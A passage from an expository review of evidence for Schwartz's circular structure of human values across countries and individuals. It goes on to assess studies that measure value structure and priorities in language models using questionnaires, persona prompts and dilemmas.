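Steinmetz and colleagues collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values from 88 studies, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. The European Social Survey supplied 95 of the tables. The researchers used software to group the tables by similarity rather than by country, which produced eight clusters. They then fitted a circle to each cluster, allowing unequal distances between the values.

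The next table labels each cluster by its most common contents. The fourth column gives the estimated correlation between values on opposite sides of the circle, corrected for measurement error. The last column gives the researchers' own judgment of whether the values appeared in the predicted places.

| Cluster | Tables | RMSEA | Correlation of opposites | Match to theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
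| Nordic students | 36 | Not available | −1.00 | Good |
| Eastern Europe, European Social Survey | 43 | .080 | .11 | Very bad |
| Mixed regions | 36 | .092 | .32 | Very bad |
| Latin European and Latin American students | 47 | .046 | −.11 | Very good |
| Europe, other studies | 35 | .094 | −.03 | Good |
| German-speaking and Nordic, European Social Survey | 50 | .057 | −.20 | Good |
| Latin Europe and English-speaking countries | 54 | .000 | .04 | Good |
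| English-speaking and Latin American, abstract value words | 17 | .038 | .62 | Bad |

Three clusters, containing 151 tables (a little under half), passed on both fit and order. Two clusters, containing a quarter of the tables and more than a third of the respondents, clearly failed. In both, the values formed two groups, one combining openness with self-enhancement and the other combining conservation with self-transcendence.

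The last cluster fitted a circle statistically, but all ten values fell in one half of it, and even the most opposed values correlated at .62. People in those samples who rated one value highly tended to rate all of them highly. Most of these studies used the Schwartz Value Survey, so its format may be partly responsible.

Region alone doesn't explain the failures. Some Eastern European tables clustered with other European studies, which came fairly close to the predicted order, but seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa fell into the mixed cluster that failed.

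### From a circle to an ellipse

In the two failing clusters, the growth–protection axis, which sets self-transcendence and openness against conservation and self-enhancement, nearly disappeared. The social–person axis, which separates values focused on other people from values focused on oneself, remained.

Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, measured how strongly each axis appeared in 98 national samples from 33 countries, using four rounds of the European Social Survey. They divided the variation in answers to the 21 items into three main sources, the two axes and acquiescence (a respondent's tendency to give similar answers to everything).

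The social–person axis accounted for between 10% and 29% of the variation. The growth–protection axis ranged from 22% in Austria in 2002 to 2% in Turkey in 2008, and fell below 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. Each of the 21 items contributes 4.8% of the total variation, so an axis that explains less than that describes very little. Across samples from the same round, the strength of the growth–protection axis correlated at .76 with a development index based on income, employment, internet access and similar indicators.

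When one axis weakens, the circle flattens into an ellipse. Suppose the social–person axis accounts for 25% of the variation and the growth–protection axis for 4%. The spread along an axis is proportional to the square root of its variance, so the map is 2.5 times as long as it is wide. The ten values can still appear in the right order around this ellipse, and a test of order may therefore pass. But if the short axis shrinks much further, the map approaches a line, and small errors are enough to put values in the wrong order.

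Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011) had reached a milder conclusion in *The Structural Organization of Human Values*, using three of the same survey rounds. They found that the data supported the circle across countries and over time, with more departures from it in less developed countries. Strack and Dobewall argue that this wording understates a very strong association between departures and lower development, and that a theory whose second dimension is missing in a tenth of European samples should no longer be called universal.

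### What centring does to opposites

Bilsky and his co-authors also correlated growth values with protection values in each country, after centring the ratings. The correlation was always negative, between about −.7 and −.4. But centring creates negative correlations by itself, so these results alone don't show that the two kinds of values conflict to some degree in every country.

A person's centred ratings always add up to zero. If that sum is zero for everyone, it has no variance. For *k* values that each have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *r̄*, the variance of the sum is

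*kσ*² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r̄σ*² = 0

and therefore

*r̄* = −1 / (*k* − 1)

If the values vary equally, centring forces the average correlation to be −.11 among the ten values and −.33 among the four higher-order values, regardless of what people think.

Centring has a larger effect on scales made of several items. Bilsky and his co-authors used five growth items and seven protection items out of 21. If all 21 items correlated equally, and so had no structure, centring would make each pair correlate at −1/20, or −.05. Averaging the items in each scale removes much of their individual variation but leaves the negative covariance between the scales. With variances of .16 and .10, the two scales would correlate at −.05 / √(.16 × .10), or about −.40. The real baseline depends on how the items correlate, but the weakest countries showed roughly as much opposition between growth and protection as centring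 would produce without any structure.

The next table shows how centring affects three invented patterns of correlation among the four higher-order values. Each cell gives the correlation in the raw ratings, then the correlation after centring.

| Pattern in the raw ratings | Same focus (e.g. openness and self-enhancement) | Same motive (e.g. openness and self-transcendence) | Opposites (e.g. openness and conservation) |
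|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | .20 → −.33 | .20 → −.33 | .20 → −.33 |
| Full circle | .20 → −.14 | .20 → −.14 | −.20 → −.71 |
| Social–person axis only | .50 → .05 | .20 → −.52 | .20 → −.52 |

In the third pattern, no two values conflict in the raw ratings, and people who care more about openness also care somewhat more about conservation. Yet after centring, openness and conservation correlate at −.52. A strongly negative centred correlation between supposed opposites therefore can't show that the circle exists. Comparing the columns is more useful, because in a circle opposites correlate more negatively than pairs with the same motive, while on a single axis both kinds of pair correlate equally negatively.

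Raw ratings mostly do not support the claim that people who value openness more than their compatriots also value conservation less. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated their analysis of data from 104 countries without centring, almost all the correlations between higher-order values were positive, even between opposites. However, the correlations came in a similar order with and without centring, which supports the weaker claim that opposing values correlate less positively than neighbouring ones. Schwartz's theory strictly requires only this weaker claim.

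Raw ratings are distorted too, because a habit of rating everything highly pushes correlations between values up, just as centring pushes them down. Schwartz prefers centred scores because he thinks people act on the relative importance of their values, which is reasonable when two values compete for the same decision.

### How the relations change with national income

Rudnev and his co-authors combined 376 national samples from six rounds of the European Social Survey, two waves of the World Values Survey, and teachers and students who had answered the Schwartz Value Survey. For each sample, they correlated the four higher-order values after centring.

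Opposing values correlated negatively in every sample. The correlations between openness and conservation ranged from −.45 to −.86, always stronger than the −.33 baseline. Those between self-transcendence and self-enhancement ranged from −.26 to −.76, so in at least one sample the opposition was weaker than the baseline.

The pairs with the same motive, openness with self-transcendence and conservation with self-enhancement, are neighbours on the circle. Yet the values in each pair correlated negatively in 375 of the 376 samples, with correlations as low as −.72. Correlations for pairs with the same focus ranged from −.45 to .60 and were mostly positive. The typical country therefore lies between the second and third rows of the invented table. Part of this pattern may come from counting hedonism, which borders self-enhancement, under openness.

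In richer countries, correlations were less negative for same-motive pairs and less positive for same-focus pairs, so the values looked more like a circle. National income alone explained up to 40% of the variation between samples in the correlation between two higher-order values. Correlations between opposites did not depend on income once the researchers controlled for schooling. The researchers conclude that the value structure tends to have one dimension in poorer countries and two in richer ones.

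The two trends are linked, because the six correlations among four centred values have to average about −.33. If the correlations between opposite values stay constant and those between same-motive pairs rise, those between same-focus pairs must fall. This is a single change, a stronger contrast between growth and protection values, although Rudnev et al. describe it as values becoming more independent of one another. The effect of income also appeared in the raw ratings, so centring did not create it.

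### A different structure or poorer measurement

The flattened circle could mean that people in poorer countries organise their values differently, or that the questionnaire measures the same organisation less well there.

Good evidence points to some measurement problems. In the 98 European samples, acquiescence accounted for 12% of the variation in Belgium in 2006 and 32% in Turkey in 2008. It was higher in less developed countries, and samples with more acquiescence had a weaker growth–protection axis (*r* = −.71). Someone who marks nearly every portrait as "like me" gives little information about what they value most.

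Rudnev and his co-authors think this bias can't be the main explanation, because it is unlikely to appear in all three questionnaires and several kinds of sample, which gave the same trend. This argument is only moderately strong. All three questionnaires use rating scales and derive from Schwartz's theory, and a habit of agreeing with everything would affect answers to all of them.

Other evidence is harder to explain as poor measurement:

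- Slovakia in 2008 had the strongest social–person axis of all 98 samples, at 29%, while its growth–protection axis was below 5%. Careless answers would have blurred both. Turkey in the same year was weak on both axes and had the most acquiescence, so there poor measurement is a good explanation.
- At a given level of income, countries with more years of schooling had a *less* circular structure. If unfamiliarity with questionnaires flattened the circle, schooling should have had the opposite effect. Schooling and income are correlated, though, so their separate effects are uncertain.
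- Fischer, Milfont and Gouveia found in 2011 that a social–personal dimension was more stable than a growth-like one among Brazilian physicians, who answered a different values questionnaire. How stable both dimensions were depended on living conditions in the physicians' communities. Doctors are presumably used to filling in forms.
- In the first round of the European Social Survey, the loadings matched across countries but the relations among the values did not.

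A third possibility fits the European data rather well. An axis appears in correlations only if people differ along it. Where nearly everyone puts safety and order first, a factor analysis has little variation between growth and protection to detect, even if each person would feel torn when the two conflicted. Strack and Dobewall found that the growth–protection axis was strongest where people on average leaned towards growth. The strength of the axis correlated at .81 with this leaning, slightly higher than its correlation with development.

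Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016) found similar evidence when they sorted Europeans into five groups by their value profiles. Four groups, with about 80% of the people, fell along the social–person axis. The fifth rated both openness and self-transcendence highly, and it was much more common in richer countries and absent from some poorer ones. On this account, the second dimension appears in a country when enough of its people belong to the fifth group.

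The flattening looks real, though response habits probably exaggerate it in countries like Turkey. The contrast between concern for others and concern for oneself is the only part of the circle that has appeared nearly everywhere with similar strength.

### The values of one person

All the results so far compare people with one another. It doesn't follow that any one person's values form a circle.

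For a single person, the circle makes a prediction about the profile of their ratings. If the value they care about most lies at angle *φ*, their rating of a value at angle *θ* should be roughly

rating = *m* + *A* cos(*θ* − *φ*)

where *m* is their average rating and *A* is how sharply they distinguish between values. Ratings should fall steadily on both sides of the favourite and be lowest opposite it. With the four higher-order values evenly spaced, this means that each pair of opposites adds up to the same total.

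| | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Second person | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The first person fits the circle perfectly, since both pairs of opposites add up to 8. The second person cares a lot about helping others and about getting ahead, and little about novelty or custom. Their pairs add up to 10 and 4, so no circle fits their scores. A population could contain many such people and still show a circle in its correlations, as long as the other differences between people followed the expected pattern.

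Rudnev and colleagues describe two studies that tested individual profiles. Gollan and Witte (2014) found that the circle fitted more than 70% of European respondents quite well, but fitted less well in southern and eastern Europe. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017) used a different method on British, American and Iranian samples and concluded that the circle describes almost every individual's priorities. The Iranian sample is a useful addition, but the two estimates differ enough that the choice of method clearly matters.

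Shared priorities may also make individuals' value profiles look more circular than they are. Nearly everywhere, people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, and these values lie on opposite sides of the circle. If everyone shared that ranking, with only random variation, each profile would partly fit the circle even though the differences between people had no structure. Researchers can check for this by subtracting the sample's average rating of each value before testing the profiles.

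Neither kind of analysis shows how one person's values change together over time. Someone who cares more than usual about excitement today may or may not care less than usual about safety, and a circle based on differences between people is compatible with both possibilities. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people repeatedly.

### Who is missing

The data on the circle are largely European. About two thirds of the 318 tables that Steinmetz and his co-authors collected came from continental Europe or Israel. Finland supplied 23 tables, India supplied one, and sub-Saharan Africa supplied 3% of the total. Students or adolescents were the respondents in 39% of the tables. The collection is also incomplete, because only 60 of the 230 researchers they asked for data sent any.

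Rudnev and his co-authors covered 104 countries, but their evidence is weakest for the countries where the circle is most in doubt. The European Social Survey has large random samples and a 21-item questionnaire. For most other countries they relied on teachers and students, who are better educated than their compatriots, or on the World Values Survey, whose results they treat with caution because it measures each value with a single item.

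Small-scale societies and people who cannot read are nearly absent from these data sets. Ethnographic records cover such societies but can't fill this gap, because they don't show which values go together.

These gaps probably make the theory look better supported than it is. The value structure is less circular in poorer countries, and researchers have sampled the poorest populations least, so an average over the available samples is likely to look more circular than an average over humanity would. The size of the difference is unknown, since the trend might level off below the income of the poorest countries studied.

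People who can't read could still take part, since about two thirds of respondents in the first round of the European Social Survey answered aloud to an interviewer. Reading the portraits to farmers or herders in their own language would take careful translation and a lot of travel, but it would show whether the growth–protection contrast is missing among them or only hard to detect with the samples used so far.

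## Language models answering value questionnaires

A language model can fill in a questionnaire any number of times, but it is one system, and a value structure appears in the correlations among the answers of many different people. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a respondent. They can treat each run of a model as a respondent, or each character that the model plays, or each of several models. Runs differ by chance, characters differ because of the researchers' instructions, and models differ because of how developers trained them.

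### Six models and the Schwartz circle

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old. Each run put all 57 items in one prompt and asked only for ratings. They ran each of five prompts 300 times at each of two temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

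The prompts differed in what they told the model about the respondent:

- **No persona:** only the questionnaire's instructions.
- **Demographics:** a random age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- **Name:** a title and a surname, such as "Ms." with a surname from one of five ethnic groups.
- **Written persona:** a short character sketch that the model had composed earlier.
- **Value anchor:** an instruction to answer as a person who holds one particular value, for example "obeying all rules and laws".

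Rozen's team then used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to map the 19 values from each set of answers. They used Procrustes matching to measure each map's distance from the human map, which came from the 49 cultural groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch surveyed. Each cell below gives the distance at temperature 0 and then at 0.7, with smaller numbers meaning a closer match.

| Model | No persona | Demographics | Name | Written persona | Value anchor |
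|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .92 / .88 | .53 / .74 | .32 / .28 | .25 / .22 | .23 / .22 |
| Gemini Pro | .87 / .69 | .42 / .75 | .71 / .57 | .39 / .28 | .11 / .11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .80 / .57 | .47 / .47 | .60 / .57 | .58 / .58 | .18 / .16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .61 / .44 | .29 / .22 | .45 / .44 | .37 / .40 | .10 / .10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .42 / .82 | .19 / .16 | .23 / .12 | .39 / .32 | .10 / .11 |
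| Gemma 2 27B | – / .64 | – / .15 | .23 / .19 | .31 / .25 | .16 / .17 |

If the researchers first scaled both maps to the same size, as is usual, each distance equals 1 minus the squared correlation between the matched coordinates. Two unrelated maps of 19 points would then differ by about .92 on average, which is GPT-4's distance without a persona. A typical cultural group in the 49-group study would differ from the combined human map by about .10, and Gemini Pro, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B came about that close with a value anchor.

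A distance of .10 still shows only that the broad layout is correct. Ordering the universalism and benevolence values as Schwartz and colleagues wrongly predicted in 2012 would produce a distance of about .17, so several values could be misplaced at GPT-4's distance of .23.

Rozen and her co-authors report that the models failed without a persona, either giving nearly the same answers every time or rating items for the same value inconsistently. They conclude that a model can't be treated as an individual with coherent priorities. That follows from the inconsistent answers but not from the repetitive ones. If one person filled in the PVQ-RR 300 times, the answers would vary only through slips of attention, and that variation would not form Schwartz's circle however orderly the person's values were.

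In these data, a model could also match human value priorities on average without matching the human value structure, because its simulated people didn't differ from each other as real people do. For many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the 19 values correlated above .8 with the human ranking, with benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. For Gemini Pro, answering under different names at temperature 0, the published averages give a rank correlation with humans of about .83, but its map was .71 from the human one.

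### Why a value anchor produces a circle

To see the anchors' effect, the researchers arranged the 19 values in circular order, shifted each set of answers so that the anchored value was at position zero, and averaged the shifted ratings. The anchored value had the highest average rating, and its neighbours were nearly as high. Ratings fell towards the far side of the circle and then rose again, following a curve close to a sine wave. Only Gemma 2 9B departed noticeably from this curve.

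That curve is enough to create the whole circle. Suppose a model told to hold one value rates all of them along the cosine curve given earlier for a single person's profile, with *A* again standing for how sharply the ratings distinguish between values, plus noise with variance *s*². If the researchers use anchors all around the circle equally often, the correlation between two values at angles *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ is

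*r* = *A*² cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) / (*A*² + 2*s*²)

This has the same form as the formula for the human circle. Here are invented ratings for four runs without noise:

| The model answers as someone who holds | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Openness | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-enhancement | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Conservation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

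Across the four runs, opposites correlate at −1 and neighbours at 0, as they should when four values are spaced 90° apart.

The circle depends on variety in people's values and on a curve relating each person's values to one another, and the model supplied only the curve. Given one anchor value for a person, it inferred the other 18 in a sensible pattern, which is a real achievement because no prompt mentioned them. The researchers supplied the variety by assigning anchors from every part of the circle. In human samples, that variety has to exist already. The growth–protection axis nearly vanishes in some European countries, perhaps because few people there lean towards growth, but it can't vanish when researchers assign growth and protection values in equal numbers.

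Prompts that specify a name or demographic details are a harder test because the model must supply the variation in values itself. With these prompts, Gemma 2 came close to the human value structure, but Gemini Pro and the smaller Llama remained far from it. The models may have encoded how values relate to one another without encoding, or without expressing, how they differ between personas such as Ms. Garcia and Mr. Kim.

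### What word meaning can explain

A model could produce the sine-like curve without having any values. Someone who wants to obey all rules and laws probably also wants never to annoy anyone, and probably does not crave constant surprises. Any competent reader can infer this from what the phrases mean, and language models are very good at interpreting text.

Survey researchers have met the same problem with human respondents. In 2014, Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues used software to score how similar in meaning the items of several workplace questionnaires were. From the wording alone, they could predict most of the pattern in people's answers about leadership and motivation, although the method did not work for a personality test. Similarity in meaning can predict which answers go together but not which respondents will give high ones, so it may explain the structure of answers but not people's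 priorities. In 2007, Ali Pakizeh, Jochen Gebauer and Gregory Maio raised a related possibility when they looked for the relations among Schwartz's values in human memory as well as in what people consider important. If people know how values relate, they can use that knowledge to describe someone whose values they don't share.

The clearest evidence that models have a map of Schwartz's values comes from a task that doesn't ask about their preferences. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) showed language models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of the ten values each text expressed. The 20 models with reliable output chose the reference label 68% of the time and had it among their top three choices 89% of the time. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the texts, so many of the models' "errors" are on texts that people also disagree about.

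Models mostly confused values that are adjacent on the circle, which accounted for 50.9% of the errors. The researchers estimated that 24.4% would be adjacent by chance, by reshuffling the errors while preserving each model's tendency to choose particular labels. Opposite values accounted for 6.4%, against 10.8% by chance. A model that confuses tradition and conformity when it reads will also tend to rate them alike when it plays a character, and this alone would push its answers towards a circular pattern.

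The confusions were lopsided, though. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism, typically because they reduced concern for everyone to kindness between individuals. Distance on a circle is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. Something else in how models read also affects the errors, perhaps that benevolence is the more familiar idea. The reference labels also came from two language models that agreed with each other, and 95% of them had the support of at least one human annotator.

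"Word meaning" here must include more than which words occur together. Rozen and colleagues point out that earlier studies, which identified values in newspapers and social media by counting words, didn't necessarily find the relations that Schwartz's theory predicts. They suggest that a text may present both sides of a dilemma, whereas a person torn between two values tends to settle on one. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence when checking a rival method. They asked models to list words describing their own values and counted which words appeared together. Apart from the pair of self-enhancement values, the result mostly contradicted Schwartz's circle.

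The inheritance explanation requires the structure to be present in text, and the structure appears to be there only for a reader who takes context into account. But Schwartz's theory, his questionnaires and hundreds of papers about them are public, and nobody has ruled out that a model learned directly from them that stimulation is opposed to tradition. A good test would use goals that no psychologist has placed on the circle and check whether the model's answers about them still fall where human answers do.

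### Factors in the models' own vocabulary

Schwartz's questionnaire can only show how Schwartz's own values relate to one another. Ye and colleagues instead collected values from text that models had written, including answers to requests for advice, and reduced them to 123 distinct values. They ran 33 models under 21 system prompts each, giving 693 respondents. They asked each respondent 123 questions seeking advice, one written to bring out each value, and used other language models to judge which values the replies supported. Principal component analysis, which summarises many correlated scores in a few dimensions, gave five factors.

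| Factor | Typical values | Most closely related Schwartz value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence | .65 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security | −.78 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security | .62 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement | .66 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism | .47 |

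Rationality has no close Schwartz counterpart. Its correlations with the Schwartz values other than universalism all fall between about −.27 and .27. Ye's team interpret this as a difference between the value systems of models and humans, and link it to models being more rational than people in many situations.

That interpretation goes further than the data. A factor shows that respondents differ on rationality, not that they score high on it. No humans gave advice under the same procedure, and they might have produced a rationality factor too. Neutrality and reliance on evidence may also describe how an assistant is supposed to answer rather than a goal it pursues, in which case the factor would mostly reflect how developers trained their chatbots.

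The other four factors are less independent of Schwartz's theory than they seem, because 20 of the 21 system prompts were Rozen's value anchors, and 19 of those name a Schwartz value (the other concerns animal welfare). Much of the variation among the 693 respondents therefore came from the theory, so it is unsurprising that most of the factors resemble it. The rationality factor is more interesting because no anchor prompted for it.

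None of the tested structures seems to describe the models' advice well. In a confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) of the same kind of scores, the five-factor model had a CFI of .68, compared with .56 for Schwartz's four higher-order values and .23 for his ten, all far below the usual threshold of .95. The five-factor model's RMSEA, .12, was slightly worse than that of either Schwartz version. The comparison also favoured the new model, because Ye's team had built it from half of these data and dropped values that loaded unclearly. For Schwartz's categories, they assigned the same vocabulary using software that scores similarity of meaning.

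The five factors could be arranged in a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following. But unlike Schwartz, Ye's team had not predicted an order in advance, so finding some circle that fits five points is weak evidence of a human-like arrangement.

### Contradictory choices in dilemmas

If a model has stable values, its choices should be consistent across pairs of values. For example, a model that ranks self-direction above conformity, and conformity above stimulation, should rank self-direction above stimulation.

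In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 3,302 dilemmas written by GPT-4o, each growing more serious over five steps. In one, someone short of money finds a wallet, and by the fourth step a stranger is threatening violence to get it. The models chose between two actions at each step. Three language models had labelled every action with one Schwartz value and, separately, with one moral foundation. Wu's team then counted how often the nine models chose each value over each of the others.

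Three models went round in a circle. The table gives the share of dilemmas in which the first-named value won.

| Comparison | GLM-4-Air | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction against conformity | .65 | .61 | .63 |
| Conformity against stimulation | .77 | .83 | .79 |
| Self-direction against stimulation | .20 | .40 | .40 |

No fixed ranking of the three values can give these results. (This kind of circle has nothing to do with Schwartz's.)

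Most of the other cases that Wu's team describe as non-transitive are much weaker. In DeepSeek-V3, care beat sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity beat fairness 57%, and care beat fairness 52%, which is a consistent ranking with one narrow margin. Several Schwartz triads are cycles only if tradition beats conformity, as the paper's table of triads shows, but the text reports conformity beating tradition, at .81, and ranks conformity higher overall.

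The genuine cycles also need careful interpretation, because the dilemmas differed from one pair of values to the next. Suppose a person gives self-direction a weight of 3, conformity 2 and stimulation 1. If the dilemmas that set stimulation against self-direction add a separate benefit worth 3 to the stimulating option, this person will choose stimulation, and their choices will look circular although their values never changed. Wu and her co-authors conclude that models have no stable moral principles and imitate patterns in their training data according to context. The results are compatible with that conclusion, but a human comparison group would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the stories. The labels are another source of error, since models often confuse neighbouring values when they read.

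### Newer models on Schwartz's ten values

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, that includes more recent models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They placed 106 models and about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in one space with a dimension for each of the ten Schwartz values. They queried each model 150,000 times across 625 scenarios, so each model has a spread of answers rather than a single score.

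Human respondents were spread widely across the value space, while the advanced models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. The proprietary models in the main comparison averaged a distance of .98 from the human mean, compared with .53 for a typical person. About 92% of the gap between the model and human distributions came from a difference in their averages rather than their spread. Most of these models were closest to the rarest of five human types, which was high in stimulation, power and self-direction and described 10.5% of respondents.

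These findings concern priorities, because a model's position doesn't show which values rise and fall together. They are also hard to reconcile with other results. Several GPT models in this study put stimulation and hedonism among their top three values, but in Wu and colleagues' dilemmas, models ranked hedonism last and stimulation eighth out of ten, and with value anchors GPT-4 put stimulation 16th of 19. The human baseline is also odd because it ranks power second worldwide, whereas Schwartz and Bardi found power near the bottom in nearly every nation. The way Zhang's team converted survey questions into the ten values may therefore measure something different from Schwartz's questionnaires, and the models' exact positions should carry little weight until someone explains the difference.

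Eleven of the 21 representative models varied less across queries than any national group of people did. It is hard to estimate a structure from answers that vary so little.

### Moral foundations in models

Studies that give models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) mostly report an average for each foundation. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), which used MFQ-2 to look for cultural bias, scored each foundation as the mean of its six items. Averaging assumes that a foundation's items measure the same thing, an assumption that failed for MFQ-1 among human respondents in many countries.

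Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, explain why their data cannot test whether language models reproduce the correlations between moral foundations. They put each item to six models in a separate conversation and recorded the probability of every answer from 1 to 6. Because the models had no record of their other answers, a 6 on one care item did not make a 6 on the next more likely. When the researchers drew simulated answers from those probabilities, the correlations between items fell towards zero. Among their 1,282 Norwegian respondents, the foundations formed two groups. Care and fairness correlated at .61 and the three binding foundations at .64 to .67 with one another, while correlations between the groups ranged from .08 to .37.

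Andersen and Dichas also found that average scores can resemble human ones for the wrong reason. Three of the six models failed an attention check based on the questionnaire's two control items. One of them answered 5 to nearly everything, which put its foundation scores close to the Norwegian means. Qwen3-8B, one of the three that passed, did so 99% of the time with the scale in its normal order but only 30% of the time when it was reversed. These results illustrate a 2025 warning by Sanne Peereboom and colleagues that a questionnaire built for people may not measure the same traits in a model, or any trait.

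Personas changed the scores substantially. Switching from a persona who cares about loyalty, institutions and tradition to one who cares about protecting vulnerable people shifted the three attentive models by a combined 20 to 33 points on the two groups of foundations, each scored from 6 to 36. A short description of a typical Norwegian survey respondent, with no information about how Norwegians answer, brought the models' profiles 44% to 77% closer to the Norwegian average. It also raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale from 30% to 98%, so this model apparently answered the questions properly only when given a persona.

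Changing the model's internal activity directly was less successful. Andersen and Dichas took the difference between a model's activity on a sentence about loyalty and on one about betrayal, and added it while the model answered. In Google's Gemma 4, loyalty rose by 5.7 points, authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9, while care and fairness fell. The equivalent change for care and fairness also lowered care and raised loyalty, authority and purity. Both changes pushed all five scores towards about 30, which suggests that they damaged the model's ability to tell the foundations apart rather than revealing a link among the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity).

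Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer the 30 items of MFQ-1 as 100 different characters, ten times per character. On a scale from 0 to 5, the standard deviation across characters averaged between .66 and 1.04 points per item, depending on the model. This is somewhat less than the variation among Norwegians, which the reliabilities and spreads reported by Andersen and Dichas imply is about 1.1 to 1.3 points per item on a scale of the same length.

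The models differed far more in how steadily they played a character than in how responsive they were to personas. Repeated answers varied by about .01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by about .30 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4. Costa and his co-authors infer that steadiness comes from the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, because it varies by developer, and that responsiveness to personas comes mostly from the initial learning, because it is similar across developers. The inference is plausible but indirect, since they did not compare models before and after the later training.

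These answers could be used to test the foundations, because each character gives the 30 items a common source of variation. Researchers could treat each character as a respondent and run the same factor analyses they ran on people. The published profiles give only a hint of the result. One character raised authority and purity together and another lowered all three binding foundations, but a third raised loyalty along with fairness. Costa's team picked these three for their large effects. Even a clean five-factor result would need cautious interpretation, because 100 characters are few for 30 items and the grouping would show how a model expects different people to answer.

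### Knowing a structure and having one

A language model that can predict what else a person cares about from one of their values does not necessarily have the human value structure itself. It has that structure if its own choices, when it hasn't been assigned a persona, are organised in the same way, so that whatever makes it favour one value also makes it favour the neighbouring ones and give less weight to the opposite ones. Similarly, an actor who plays a miser convincingly knows how greed relates to other motives, but the performance doesn't show whether the actor is generous.

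There is good evidence that language models know how human values are structured. When prompted with value anchors, several models produced nearly the same map of values as humans, and when models misread a value, they mostly mistook it for a neighbouring one. Newer and more capable models are very unlikely to be worse at this, although Rozen's study tested the anchors only on models up to 2024.

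Evidence for having is much thinner, partly because the test is harder to set up. A model's default character is one respondent, and one respondent has no correlations. What it can have is a profile, which researchers can compare with the circle as they do for a single person. Here is the average ranking in Wu's dilemmas, which stayed much the same over the five steps:

universalism, benevolence, security, self-direction, conformity, tradition, achievement, stimulation, power, hedonism

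The model's ranking fits Schwartz's circle fairly well. The top two values, universalism and benevolence, are neighbours on the circle, the values on either side of them rank in the upper or middle part, and power and hedonism, from the far side, rank at the bottom. Achievement should rank lower, because it is furthest from the top pair, and security ranks higher than its position predicts, perhaps because the dilemmas keep escalating into emergencies. But most people rank these values in a similar order, so a model that had merely picked up common human priorities would produce much the same profile.

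Many models seem to have stable priorities. Ye and colleagues measured 17 models' values twice, once from ordinary advice questions and once from prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, with no value anchor. The two profiles correlated at .87 on average, though at only .19 for an early Mistral model. This is evidence that the models have values in the modest sense of consistent leanings, but it doesn't show how those values relate to one another.

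The most relevant finding comes from Zhang and colleagues, who placed models in scenarios with increasing economic, social or physical pressure and recorded how each value shifted from a neutral baseline. Power, stimulation and hedonism moved most, and universalism and benevolence hardly moved. They concluded that self-enhancement and openness values shifted easily, while self-transcendence and conservation values resisted change. This split follows the social–person axis, the one part of Schwartz's circle that appears nearly everywhere among people. It is only a hint that models share this structure, because values that are equally easy to move need not move in the same direction, and because there are doubts about how Zhang's team measured the ten values.

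Researchers could test directly whether a model's own values are linked by changing one and measuring the others. For example, they could train a model to favour novelty in restaurant and travel recommendations, without mentioning character or values, and then see whether its advice on unrelated matters also leaned towards independence and away from custom and caution. If it did, the model's values would be linked much as human values are. If only the recommendations changed, the model would be able to describe Schwartz's circle in people without having values arranged that way itself. Researchers would also need to compare the result with a model trained on a value from the opposite side of the circle, since any extra training can weaken a model's usual behaviour.

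## Whether a shared human structure explains similar model values

Language models from competing developers tend to rank values alike. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for this. Han and colleagues collected 104 questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. People recruited online rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts and filled in the PVQ-21. A reply counted as a measure of benevolence, for example, if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it. Han and colleagues then had 44 models rate the same replies, and centred the ratings.

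Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition, with the other values near the middle. These contrasts were stronger in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4o wrote every reply, so some of the agreement among models may reflect a shared preference for chatbot-style writing.

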